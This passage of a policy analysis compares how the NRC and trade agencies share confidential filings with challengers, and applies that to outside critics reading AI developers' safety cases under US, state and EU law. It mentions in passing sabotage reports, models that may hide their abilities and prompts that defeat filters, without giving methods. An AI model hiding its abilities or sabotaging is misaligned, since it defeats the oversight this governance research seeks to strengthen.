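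### Commercial secrets and hazardous ones

The fairly good record of keeping prices and production figures secret is probably a good guide to how well people would protect much of an AI safety case. Training costs, staff surveys and unreleased test scores resemble the material in trade cases because competitors would like to have them and they lose value as they go out of date. A rival gains little, for example, from learning what a developer spent on a model three generations ago.

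Some of the trade data may not have needed protection. In February 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that the ITC had no statutory authority to automatically treat all questionnaire responses as confidential. Mishandling a harmless answer still counts as a breach, so the 25 cases are a poor measure of how much damage was done.

A prompt that defeats a filter may stop working once the developer fixes the filter, but instructions for making a toxin could be useful for decades. The number of people who see a leak also matters less for hazardous information than for commercial information. If a company's prices leak to five strangers, it can ask them to delete the file and will usually suffer no great loss if one of them doesn't. A single copy of a workable weapon design may be enough to cause serious harm if it reaches the wrong person.

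Leaks of trade secrets and leaks of hazardous information also harm different people. A company whose trade secrets leak has strong reason to look for the leak, complain and sue. When hazardous information leaks, most of the harm may fall on members of the public who never knew the document existed. One breach for every 190 applications might be tolerable for the sake of fair hearings in trade cases, but it would be far too many for instructions that could be used to kill thousands of people.

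Critics seldom need such instructions, though the objection would be decisive if they did. A critic can judge most claims about a filter from the number of test requests, how the developer chose them and what it counted as a failure, without seeing the model's weights or the answers that got through.

A critic who suspects that the test prompts were too easy has to see some of them. METR's doubts about Anthropic's sabotage reports, for example, were largely about whether the tests were sensitive enough. The developer could show a sample from a less dangerous subject, or prompts that defeated a filter it has since replaced. If neither would answer the question, a government specialist with a security clearance could read the real prompts and report whether they were hard enough.

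### Which safeguards prevent which failures

Agencies and developers can combine several safeguards, but each deals with a different way of losing a secret.

| Safeguard | Failure it mainly prevents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Background check | Access by someone with a known history of crime or dishonesty | Honest mistakes, hackers, and people with clean records who decide to leak |
| Reading room | Insecure copies, forgotten archives and files attached by mistake | Anything the reader remembers |
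| Logged access | Browsing that nobody notices, and leaks that nobody can trace | Leaks by someone who had good reason to open the file |
| Partial disclosure | Loss of details the critic never needed | Careless handling of whatever the critic does receive |
| Penalties | Deliberate misuse by people with a career to lose | Hackers, and leakers who are abroad or willing to be punished |

Background checks would probably have prevented few, if any, of the 25 trade breaches, which were mostly mistakes by experienced professionals. Such checks make more sense where one malicious reader could do enormous harm, as with Safeguards Information (SGI).

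One firm in the 2023 summary kept confidential files after its case ended, and a lawyer who had not signed the protective order used one as a template in an unrelated case. About five years after the firm said it had destroyed everything, it found more files in a misnamed archive folder. None of this could have happened if the documents had stayed in a supervised reading room. But reading rooms are harder for critics to use, because they have to travel and can't easily compare a passage with their own work.

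Access logs are cheaper and less of a nuisance. In a 2022 case, a contractor mistakenly gave a law firm's client unlimited access to the firm's files for a day, and the client opened 14 confidential ones. The lawyer responsible learned of this roughly 14 months later. An automatic alert for unauthorised access would have revealed it at once. Logging would work less well against a critic who was entitled to read a document and then described it to a friend.

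Bans work best on people who need regular access. A trade lawyer barred from the ITC for seven years loses much of their livelihood. The ITC's rules favour people who need regular access, admitting economists and consultants only if they work under a lawyer covered by the order or regularly appear before the ITC. An academic who reviews one AI safety case and never wants to see another has much less to lose. At least for hazardous material, a scheme for AI would therefore need penalties that also affect people who don't need further access, such as the criminal penalties that already apply to SGI.

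Of these safeguards, only partial disclosure limits the harm however the leak happens, because a critic can't carelessly reveal information they never received, and a hacker can't steal it from them. It also gives great power to whoever decides what the critic needs, as BREDL found when the NRC withheld its description of the attackers.

Most of the breaches in the trade record happened at publication, which suggests that a critic's report should be checked before it is published. None of these provides that safeguard. A developer doing the checking could delay or soften criticism, so an independent reviewer with a short deadline, who could remove only protected details, would be safer for the critic. Any such check can still miss something. In one of the 2023 cases, a firm sent its draft brief to opposing counsel, who approved it for public filing without noticing that it contained their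 own client's secrets.

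## Whether access comes in time and reaches capable critics

Critics who can be trusted with secrets still need the evidence early enough to use it. Suppose a challenger asks the NRC for Safeguards Information (SGI), and the staff take all the time the agency's standard access order allows. The staff move for a protective order 190 days after the hearing notice. If a judge grants it on day 200, the challenger gets the documents by day 203 and has until day 228 to file contentions. The other participants answer by day 253, and the challenger replies by day 260. The judge cannot decide before then whether any contention deserves a hearing.

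A new NRC hearing rule took effect on 3 December 2026. The agency now expects to finish the whole hearing at about day 260 in the most complex cases and well before that in simpler ones.

### What the new deadlines do to security objections

The NRC announced the rule on 30 October and published it on 3 November. It covers cases whose hearing notices appear from 3 December. *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings* (Gayed, 2026), an analysis for investors, describes the rule's three tracks. The Standard track is for the most complex cases, such as an application for a new reactor whose design hasn't already been approved. The Focused track covers most renewals and most amendments requested by licensees. The Expedited track includes some applications to raise a reactor's power output slightly.

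Each hearing notice must now give a Standard Hearing Completion Date, which is day 262 for a Standard case and day 217 for a Focused one. In a Standard case, challengers have 60 days to file, and the judges have up to 35 days after the last reply to rule on admitting the contentions, then up to 135 days to decide them. These periods add up to 262 days if the other parties get 25 days to answer and the challenger gets seven to reply, as in the Urenco access order. The first ruling on contentions would then come by day 127, which is 101 days before the SGI contentions in the example are due.

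The table compares the tracks, assuming a judge grants access to Sensitive Unclassified Non-Safeguards Information (SUNSI) on day 50 and to SGI on day 200.

| | Standard | Focused | Expedited |
|---|---|---|---|
| General deadline for contentions | Day 60 | Day 45 | Day 30 |
| Contentions based on SUNSI due | Day 78 | Day 78 | Day 78 |
| Contentions based on SGI due | Day 228 | Day 228 | Day 228 |
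| Standard Hearing Completion Date | Day 262 | Day 217 | Day 147 to 162 |
| SGI contentions compared with that date | 34 days before | 11 days after | 66 to 81 days after |

The conclusion that security objections would arrive late is an inference from the access schedule in the 2025 Urenco notice and the 2026 hearing deadlines. The NRC could shorten the access schedule to fit the deadlines, and the staff might finish long before day 190. The Expedited column may rarely matter, since a small increase in power probably involves little security information. The Focused column matters more, because a request like Duke's to test plutonium fuel at Catawba would probably be a Focused case today.

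Challengers who need only SUNSI are better placed. Their briefing would end on day 110, so a Standard-track judge who took the full 35 days would rule on their contentions by day 145, 18 days after the other contentions. A judge could reasonably hear the two sets together. On the same assumptions, an SGI contention would get its first ruling by day 295 and a decision by day 430.

The NRC's March proposal allowed for some late objections by leaving room in the schedule for two complete hearings, one on the first contentions and another on contentions that arose later. Anyone filing late would have to show good cause, meaning that the contention rested on new and materially different information. The proposal also set a Standard Record Closure Date around when judges should decide the first round. After that date, a challenger would have to meet the agency's test for reopening the record, which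 the NRC expected only critical issues to pass.

If the NRC applied that test to contentions based on restricted documents, a Focused-track challenger could face it solely because a background check took six months. The NRC could prevent this by treating any contention filed within 25 days of getting the documents as timely. Without such a provision, the challenger might have to ask for more time. Gayed reports that judges can extend their deadlines only in "extraordinary circumstances", and a background check that takes as long as the NRC planned for would probably not qualify.

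A late objection might also fail to delay the licence. Under the March proposal, a new contention would not count as pending until the judge found good cause for it, so that nobody could delay a licence simply by filing a contention. The judge's decision would take effect immediately by default, even if the losing side appealed. A plant could therefore already be operating under its security plan by the time a challenger proved on appeal that the plan was inadequate.

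In Catawba, the board decided the security contention 451 days after it issued the protective order, even though the challengers already held clearances. That is more than twice the time the NRC now allows for an entire Focused case. Disputes over further documents caused some of the delay. Under a strict deadline, those disputes might have been settled sooner, but the hearing might also have had to begin before they were settled.

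### Why the NRC shortened its hearings

The NRC was carrying out instructions from Congress and the president. Congress told it in the 2024 ADVANCE Act to finish hearings on certain reactor applications within two years of accepting the applications for review. President Trump's Executive Order 14300 then set limits of 18 months for a final decision on any new reactor and one year for a decision on keeping an existing one running. The NRC also expects many more applications. Its old schedule allowed about nine months for the evidentiary part of a hearing, but that part usually took substantially longer. The new target is three and a half to four and a half months.

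Orrick, a law firm that advises the nuclear industry, argues in *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) that hearings have sometimes led to long litigation over issues with little effect on safety or the environment. That criticism is fair when a weak contention takes years to resolve, but it is a less persuasive reason to hurry someone who has not yet seen the evidence, since nobody can tell in advance whether a withheld page reveals a serious problem.

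The NRC expects the final rule to save $67.4 million between 2026 and 2030, nearly half of it for applicants. It estimates that 15 cases a year will draw hearing requests, that judges will grant requests in about 60% of them, and that about a third will reach an evidentiary hearing. Applicants, challengers and the NRC together would spend $46.5 million a year on contested cases, down from $59.9 million.

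The shorter deadlines are likely to be harder on challengers than on applicants. A company chooses when to apply and can prepare its experts for months beforehand, while its opponents usually start preparing when the notice appears. Hearings must now begin immediately after a judge admits a contention. Gayed lists exceptions for when the NRC staff cannot yet take a position and for when a party plans to seek dismissal or a ruling without a hearing, but none for a challenger who is still waiting for documents. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Up & Atom*, expects the shorter deadlines to require more work early in a case but make the schedule more certain.

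### Which proposals survived

The NRC kept the shorter filing periods for Focused and Expedited cases but left the period for Standard cases at 60 days. It dropped two proposals that would have been hard on challengers. One would have required them to present more of their evidence in their first filing, which is difficult for anyone whose evidence is in a withheld document. The other would have separated rulings on standing from rulings on contentions. The law firm Pillsbury explained in its comments on the proposal that the NRC hoped separate rulings would let it avoid assessing contentions from people who turned out to lack standing.

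The final rule also gives judges 10 to 20 more days for several decisions. Gayed thinks these concessions weaken any argument that the NRC has shut challengers out, and calls the result "a clock, not a higher wall". The test for admitting a contention has not changed, as he says, but for someone waiting for SGI, a deadline that passes before the documents arrive is as much of an obstacle as a stricter test.

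The reduced disclosure requirements also remained in place. NRC staff no longer have to compile a hearing file, a collection of the main documents about an application. Parties generally do not have to hand over internal text and voice messages. Challengers have to identify the withheld documents they need before they can request them, and without the hearing file they may find it harder to work out which ones exist.

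Challengers to new uranium enrichment plants lose more, because the NRC has moved these cases from its formal hearing procedures to simplified ones. Before the change, the formal procedures in the NRC's *Agency Rules of Practice and Procedure* included subpoenas, written questions and depositions, in which lawyers question witnesses under oath before the hearing. The simplified procedures generally prohibited this kind of discovery. The loss matters because answers to questions can change a reviewer's conclusions, as they did when METR assessed Anthropic's report.

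Gayed says people without a lawyer can still represent themselves. This helps a resident near a plant, but it doesn't settle whether an association can appear through a member who isn't a lawyer. It is also unclear whether the NRC went ahead with abolishing discretionary intervention, the route into a hearing that most AI researchers would need. Gayed reports only that the test for standing has not changed.

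### How quickly an AI safety case goes out of date

A licensed reactor may run for decades, so a challenger delayed by a year can still be arguing about the same plant. AI developers revise their models and safety arguments much faster. Anthropic's risk reports are due every three to six months, so it would have to produce at least one more, and possibly two, in the 260 days that an SGI request could take.

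The first version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 was dated 11 February 2026. If a critic had asked that day for its redacted passages under a copy of the NRC's rules, the dates would have been roughly these:

| | Signed agreement only, as for SUNSI | Background check, as for SGI |
|---|---|---|
| Judge grants access | 2 April | 30 August |
| Critic receives the passages | 5 April | 2 September |
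| Objections due | 30 April | 27 September |
| Briefing ends | 1 June | 29 October |

By the dates in the second column, Anthropic had already published its August report, which covered the models it had in July. METR had also published a review of part of it by the time the briefing would have ended. The critic would have been arguing about an old model and, quite possibly, about monitoring that Anthropic had since changed. The dates in the first column fall between the two reports, when criticism could still have influenced the later one.

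METR's invited review took 29 days, even though METR already knew the company and did not have to prove it needed the passages or wait for a judge. The review still came after the model had been in public use for weeks. An outsider who hopes to influence a release has to start while the developer is still drafting its case, as METR did with the 2025 pilot report.

A developer could delay releasing its model until the critics finished their review. A delay of several months would be easy to justify if the developer suspected that the model could help someone build a biological weapon. But a developer that waited alone would fall behind its rivals, and it would probably resist a review that its opponents could prolong. A short review with a fixed end would be easier to defend, provided that the developer had to hand over the documents on the first day and that handing them over late would delay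 its release.

A review that arrives too late for one model can still be useful for the next, because developers reuse their arguments. METR's May review, for example, built on its March review. A critic who had to request access separately for each report would lose much of this benefit.

### Who could do the work

An NRC challenger who gets SGI has 25 days to file contentions based on it. The six reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini each worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly 78 working days in total. Doing that much work in 25 calendar days, or about 18 working days, would take four or five people working full time. Six people working one day a week would complete a little over a quarter of it.

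Few university researchers can drop their teaching and other projects at a few weeks' notice. Someone who can judge whether a model is hiding its abilities may also know little about biological weapons or computer security, and a safety case can depend on all three. A test of technical competence for access to AI safety filings should therefore let a team qualify together. It should also accept practical experience as well as degrees, because some of the people best at breaking safeguards have few formal qualifications.

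The application fee is small compared with the cost of lawyers and experts. Background checks for six people would cost $2,214 at the January 2025 rate. The NRC estimates that an applicant will spend 3,025 hours on each case under the new rule, down from 3,925. If a challenger's lawyers worked a third as long and charged $300 an hour, they would cost about $300,000. Experts paid $1,000 a day for 78 days would add $78,000. These hourly and daily rates are guesses, and some lawyers and experts work for free, but a small group clearly cannot take on many such cases.

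Well-funded organisations like METR could afford this, but developers already invite them in. A right of access would matter most to critics whom no developer would invite, and many of them have little money.

Conflicts of interest further reduce the number of suitable people. An AI researcher may work for a rival developer, own shares in one, rely on the company under review for free use of its models, or hope to work there. Excluding everyone with such ties could leave a panel that knows little about how developers build and test their models.

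It helps to separate bias from commercial interest. A scheme could bar competitors' staff and significant shareholders from commercially sensitive material, while letting the developer's longtime public opponents read it. Researchers who depend on the developer's goodwill may instead be too gentle. They should have to disclose that dependence, and nobody should treat their approval as an independent opinion.

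### Clearing people in advance

Most of the delay for SGI comes from the background check, which does not depend on the details of any one case. If challengers could complete it beforehand, the staff could treat their requests much like requests for SUNSI and aim to move for a protective order by day 40 instead of day 190. If a judge ruled 10 days later, contentions would be due on day 78. In a Focused case, that would be 139 days before the completion date instead of 11 days after it.

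The NRC's staff planned such a scheme in 2007, but their later access orders left it out. It would be more useful now, because the deadlines are shorter and many applications are predictable. Gayed reports that the NRC expects 31 applications to raise reactors' power by 2032, and that 12 will come from one company, Constellation. Groups near Constellation's plants could decide now which experts they might need. AI critics could do the same, since they know roughly when a developer's next risk report is due.

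Advance clearance would not shorten arguments about who needs to know what, which took up months at Catawba. The agency would also have to pay for checks, or charge people for them, and some of those people would never use their clearance. But these drawbacks seem small compared with letting a right of access expire before anyone can use it.

### A standing panel

A regulator or an independent body could appoint a panel of 20 or 30 people with different specialities in advance, and call on a few of them whenever a developer submitted a safety case. It would check the members' backgrounds and finances once and update the results every year. Members would not have to show that the model could harm them personally, and they could start reading on the first day.

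Whoever appoints the panel would then decide who counts as a critic. A panel chosen for its good relations with developers would add little to what METR's staff at Anthropic already provide. To prevent this, civil society groups and universities could each appoint some members, and all members could serve fixed terms that neither the developer nor the regulator could cut short. Because a panel of 30 people cannot know everything, an outsider with a specific, well-supported objection should still be able to ask for access.

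### Paying for opposition

Since 1992, Congress has barred the NRC from spending its appropriations on challengers' costs. In California utility cases, by contrast, the Public Utilities Code lets a group that represents customers recover reasonable fees from the utility if it contributes substantially to the regulator's decision and if taking part without reimbursement would cause it significant financial hardship.

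California's rule discourages frivolous objections, but it would fit AI safety cases badly. Groups get the money only after the decision, so they have to find a lawyer and experts who can wait to be paid. The rule also gives critics a reason to find fault, yet a critic who studies a safety case for a month and concludes that it is sound has done useful work and should be paid for it. The rule would have been hard to apply to the Catawba challengers, because the Commission threw out the conditions they had helped to win.

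A better arrangement for AI would be for an independent body to charge developers a fee and use it to pay critics a fixed rate in advance. Developers would have no say in who received the money, and payment would not depend on the verdict. The body would have to reject some applicants, who would have reason to suspect favouritism unless it published its criteria and the names of the people it funded.

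### Review that continues after release

The NRC's plan for two rounds of hearings suggests a way to give critics access without a long delay. Before release, critics could spend a few weeks examining the most important claims, such as whether the safeguards against weapons misuse work. After release, they could examine the rest of the safety case and any new evidence from public use. If they found a serious flaw, the developer would have to fix it, restrict the model or explain publicly why it had done neither.

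Giving critics access to safety filings after a model's release would work best for models that a company runs on its own computers, because the company can quickly tighten a filter or withdraw a feature. It would help less with dangers that arise inside the company, where staff may use a model for months before the public can. It would help almost not at all with a model whose weights the developer has published, since nobody can recall the copies, so critics would have to finish examining that model's dangerous capabilities before release.

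## Whether current law gives outside critics a way in

A frontier AI developer can choose to show its safety case to outside critics, but no US agency has the legal authority to make it do so, or to give critics a copy that the government already holds. The NRC and FERC have that authority in their own fields. Agencies lack it for frontier AI mainly because none of them holds a formal proceeding to decide whether a developer may release a model.

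### What the nuclear and energy systems rely on

Restricted access at the NRC and FERC depends on six legal parts:

- a decision to contest, such as whether to grant or renew a licence
- a right to take part, which the Atomic Energy Act gives to people whose interests a reactor licence may affect
- authority to withhold documents from the public, which comes from the statutes on SGI and CEII and from the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act
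- authority to share those documents with named outsiders, usually under a protective order or a non-disclosure agreement
- penalties for people who disclose what they have read
- someone to settle disputes over access, such as a Licensing Board

To give outside critics access, an agency must be able to share the documents it withholds from the public. It also needs a decision to make, because otherwise a critic may find a serious flaw that nobody has to act on. Finally, it needs the complete document or the power to make the company supply it.

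The US government may already have some informal influence over AI releases. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. But an informal understanding between officials and developers gives outsiders no notice to respond to or hearing to join.

### Why an agency cannot simply pass on a trade secret

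The Trade Secrets Act forbids federal officers and employees to disclose trade secrets and other confidential business information that they learn through their work, unless another law authorises it. The act makes no exception for recipients who sign a non-disclosure agreement. If a developer gave the Commerce Department its unredacted safety case, an official who shared it with a well-qualified critic under such an agreement could be committing a crime. Offenders face a fine, up to a year in prison and the loss of their job.

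The Freedom of Information Act does not supply the missing authority. Its exemptions let an agency refuse to release a record but do not forbid release, as the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979). Chrysler had given the government reports about the make-up of its workforce and sued to stop a defence agency from releasing them. The Court held that the Trade Secrets Act could prohibit the release. An agency regulation could authorise the release only if Congress had granted the agency the necessary power and the agency had followed proper rulemaking procedure. The government relied partly on a general statute about how departments manage their records, but the Court held that this statute did not grant the necessary power.

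In *CNA Financial Corp. v. Donovan* (1987), a federal appeals court held that the Trade Secrets Act covers at least as much as exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects confidential commercial information. So although exemption 4 only permits an official to keep a redacted passage secret, the Trade Secrets Act usually requires the official to do so unless a law allows disclosure.

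Exemption 4 is also a poor fit for the most dangerous parts of a safety case, because it covers commercial information that the government obtains from someone else. A developer's list of prompts that defeat its filter would probably qualify, but a similar list compiled by government testers might not. Congress has not passed a statute for AI like those that protect SGI and CEII, so officials might have to classify the testers' list or find another exemption.

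The NRC can share an applicant's secrets because Congress gave it hearing powers and it has long had a rule that provides for protective orders. FERC often doesn't have to share secrets itself, because its rules make the company send the document straight to the person who asked for it. The Trade Secrets Act doesn't prevent this, since it restricts officials and not companies that hand over their own secrets. An AI regulator could use the same method without ever holding a copy, though it would need statutory power to order the company to send the document.

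The act would do little to deter critics from leaking, because it punishes officials. A developer could sue a critic for breaking an agreement or misusing a trade secret, and prosecutors could bring charges for deliberate theft of one. But a dangerous detail with no commercial value may not count as a trade secret, so a scheme that covered such details would need its own penalties.

Congress also has to be careful with secrets that companies have already submitted. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned safety data that Monsanto had filed to sell pesticides. Between 1972 and 1978 the law guaranteed that such data would stay confidential, and the Supreme Court held that breaking this guarantee could amount to taking the company's property, for which the government would have to pay. Monsanto had no such claim for data it filed after 1978, when it knew that the law allowed some disclosure.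 A statute on AI safety cases would therefore be less open to such claims if it applied only to filings made after it passed and developers knew in advance who might read them.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though the law does not require them to use outside evaluators.

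Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Nobody outside the company gets a right to read that text, but the company should still have it if a court or the state's attorney general demands it in that time.

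SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of risks from models they use internally. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The office may pass safety incident reports and certain reports from employees, but not the summaries, to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies.

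In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) expect the way California applies SB 53 to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. The office could not apply the law in a way that admits critics, though, because "need to know" in SB 53 refers to the office's own personnel. At the NRC, an outsider can pass a "need to know" test. A critic also could not sue a developer for civil penalties under SB 53, since only the attorney general can do that.

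Amendments to New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, brought it close to SB 53. Large developers will have to publish their frameworks and may redact them on similar grounds if they explain the redactions. They will report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. As in California, critics will be able to read the public version and complain about it, but will have no way to demand the rest. Illinois has also passed a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study of the three states by the think tank AEI.

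### The European Union

The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable general-purpose models, can expect to see much more than California's officials do. The EU AI Act requires developers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out how. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter agree to give the AI Office a Model Report containing their risk assessment and their reasons for thinking the model is safe enough to release. They must normally deliver it by the time the model goes on sale in the EU, and may redact it only where national security law requires.

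Signatories publish only a summary of the report, if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and others involved in applying the act to protect trade secrets and other confidential information.

Outsiders can see more if the Commission appoints them. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or choose independent experts to do so on its behalf, with access that can extend to the source code. A critic appointed this way could learn a great deal, but would be working for the Commission and answering its questions.

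The Code of Practice also asks developers to have independent external evaluators test their models. Developers can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. After release, they should give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the model for further testing, and publish their criteria for choosing evaluators.

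Published criteria are better than invitation-only access because a rejected critic can compare their qualifications with the requirements. But the developer decides who meets the requirements, and the applicants it accepts may test the model but not read the hidden parts of the Model Report.

The Commission does not license models before release, but it can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one. A company that builds products on someone else's model can complain to the AI Office that the model's developer has broken the AI Act. The complaint does not give the company a right to read the Model Report, and the act has no equivalent of Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, which gives vetted researchers access to data.

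### Three federal bills

Congress is considering three bills that would regulate frontier AI more strictly than the states do. Hashim and colleagues explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ in who would do the evaluations.

The FRONTIER Act relies on independent verification organisations, private bodies that the regulator would license. The July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) would have applied this to developers that, over three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. The organisation would judge whether the developer's precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

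A verification organisation could lose its licence if a model it had verified proved inadequate. It could keep the licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate correction, which the developer ignored. This would give verifiers a strong reason to put criticism in writing, even when the developer would prefer them not to.

Large developers, a wider group, would have to publish their frameworks and pay for a yearly audit by an outside auditor with no financial interest in them. The regulator could set standards for how developers justify redactions. It would also have to write rules for handling sensitive information and protecting trade secrets. The part of the July text that lists these rules provides for sending reports securely to state attorneys general who ask to take part, but not for giving opponents access.

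The verification organisations' reports would be hard for outsiders to get. PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, a summary of the July bill, explains that the bill would exempt the reports and their supporting material from the Freedom of Information Act. Developers could keep sensitive parts confidential while giving the regulator unredacted copies. The regulator would then have the material a critic wanted to see, but the Trade Secrets Act would generally stop it from sharing the commercial parts.

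The regulator probably could not get round this with a rule of its own. *Chrysler* requires a real grant of authority, and a power to protect trade secrets does not obviously include a power to share them. The regulator might do better by appointing critics to the expert panels allowed for in the July text, which would advise it on licensing verification organisations. Panel members might have to examine how a verifier had reached its judgement, though they would not decide whether a model was safe.

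According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, the July version would also let the Commerce Secretary order a developer to suspend or restrict a model, including one the developer used only internally. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues describe the new version as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

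Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. In September, his *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) had praised the idea of placing "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and called for legislation to require it. The bill also relies on verification organisations, but it would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model.

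This is the closest any of the bills comes to an NRC licence, because critics would have a decision to contest before release, but they would not automatically get a hearing. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, an agency must hold a trial-type hearing only if another statute requires it to decide on the record after an opportunity for a hearing. Without such a provision, the regulator could approve a model after reading the developer's papers and a verifier's report, without hearing from opponents.

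The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the developer used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. The evaluators might know more about a safety case than anyone else outside the company. But if they were federal employees, the Trade Secrets Act would apply to them, and they might be unable to discuss most of the case with critics.

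In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill's sponsors promised "strong government oversight and due process" but did not explain who would be entitled to that process. A developer whose model the government had blocked is a likely candidate. But that hearing would begin only after the government had refused a model, and critics would most want a hearing when it was about to approve one. At the NRC, challengers can contest a licence that the agency's staff support.

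Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. Anthropic's schedule calls for three to six risk reports in that time.

### The auditors promised to the White House

Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The Reuters article *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) names six companies that had agreed to do so: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They made this promise in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September.

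The auditors will probably see material that the public cannot, since an audit of published documents would add little. But each company will hire its own auditor, as it would for its accounts, and its opponents will have no part in the process. Two weeks before the companies signed the accord, the advocacy group ARI (2026) published a letter in which a coalition complained that voluntary transparency commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and asked the Senate to make independent audits mandatory. Even this coalition, which included consumer groups and AI safety organisations, did not ask for opponents to have access to unredacted filings.

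### How the laws and bills compare

The California, New York and EU laws give opponents no right to read unredacted safety filings. The published descriptions of the MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts mention no such right either, and the accord's auditors work for the companies. A dash in the table means those descriptions do not cover the point.

| | Decision to contest | Right to take part | Authority to withhold | Authority to share with outsiders | Penalties for critics who leak | Someone to settle access disputes |
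|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC licensing | Licence | People with standing | Yes | Yes, under a protective order | Yes | Licensing Board |
| SB 53 | None | None | Yes | Incident and employee reports only, to other public bodies | None specific to AI | None |
| RAISE Act | None | None | Yes | No right for critics | None specific to AI | None |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Order to restrict or recall a model | Complaints from companies that build on it | Yes | Experts the Commission appoints | None specific to critics | None for critics |
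| FRONTIER Act, July text | Verifiers' licences and emergency orders | None in its list of required rules | Yes | State attorneys general who opt in | – | – |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | – | – | – | – | – |
| SAFE AI Act | Power to block a release | – | – | – | – | – |
| White House Accord | None | None | Left to the company | Auditors the company hires | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |

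The bills' main contribution would be to require a regulator to approve or block models. Once that requirement exists, Congress could add rights for critics in a few paragraphs. Adding them to a law like SB 53 would be much harder, because nobody decides under that law whether a model is safe enough.

### What a lawsuit can do

An American critic's best chance of forcing a developer to hand over unredacted documents today is probably to sue it. In an ordinary civil case, each side can demand documents that are relevant and proportionate to the dispute. Under rule 26(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can order a company to disclose a trade secret but limit who sees it or set conditions on its disclosure. If a model helped someone attack a hospital's computers, for example, the hospital might sue the developer and obtain test results for the safeguard that failed.

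This route has most of the six parts, including a judge, penalties and a decision that somebody has to make. But the hospital would have to suffer the attack first. It could demand only documents relevant to its own claim, and its lawyers usually could not publish what they found. The developer might also settle before handing anything over.

The SAFE AI Act would open this route to more people by making developers liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, but a critic whom no model had harmed would still have no grounds to sue.

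### What a statute would need

A statute that gave critics real access would have to fill each gap in the table and require the developer to file its full safety case. Some of this could happen without legislation.

| Provision | By contract | By agency rule under present law |
|---|---|---|
| The developer files the complete safety case | Yes, if the developer agrees | No US agency has a general power to demand it |
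| An official decides whether the model may be released, and answers critics' objections | No, but the developer can promise to respond | No |
| Critics can take part without showing personal harm | Yes, in a private review | Only in a proceeding that a statute creates |
| Approved critics can read protected material | Yes, if the developer supplies it | Only with a grant of power from Congress |
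| The material stays exempt from the Freedom of Information Act | Not needed if the government holds no copy | Only as far as existing exemptions apply |
| People who leak face penalties | Damages and loss of access | Loss of access, but no new crimes |
| A neutral person rules on access by a fixed date | Yes, an arbitrator | Only in a proceeding that a statute creates |

Congress has already written the hardest of these provisions for another field. The Tariff Act requires the US International Trade Commission to share companies' data in import-injury cases, but exempts classified information and specific information that there is "a clear and compelling need" to withhold. Similar wording for AI would let critics read about testing methods and failed safeguards while allowing the regulator to withhold instructions for making a toxin.

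The statute should also cite exemption 3 of the Freedom of Information Act, which covers material that another law protects. Laws enacted since 2009 must cite that exemption to qualify for it. Without the citation, a regulator might have to rely on exemption 4, which covers confidential commercial information, to withhold details that are dangerous but not commercial.

Critics would need some protection too. In *Seattle Times Co. v. Rhinehart* (1984), the Supreme Court upheld an order barring a newspaper from publishing what it had learned from its opponent's documents in a lawsuit. The newspaper could still publish the same facts if it got them from another source. A statute could give AI critics the same freedom and make the developer prove that a disputed finding came from the restricted file.

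Congress could let people without a personal stake take part in agency proceedings, because the constitutional rules on standing apply only to federal courts. A critic who lost and wanted to appeal to a court would still have to show a concrete injury. If a statute gave critics a right to see the documents, being refused access might count as one. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let voters sue on similar grounds, over information that they argued election law required a lobbying organisation to disclose. Disagreement with the regulator's final decision would be harder to present as an injury.

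With these provisions in place, the regulator could settle the rest by rule. It could write the standard agreement, decide which material required a background check, clear a panel of critics in advance and set the deadlines. It could also revise these rules as it learned which requests caused trouble. That would be difficult if Congress had fixed every detail in the statute.

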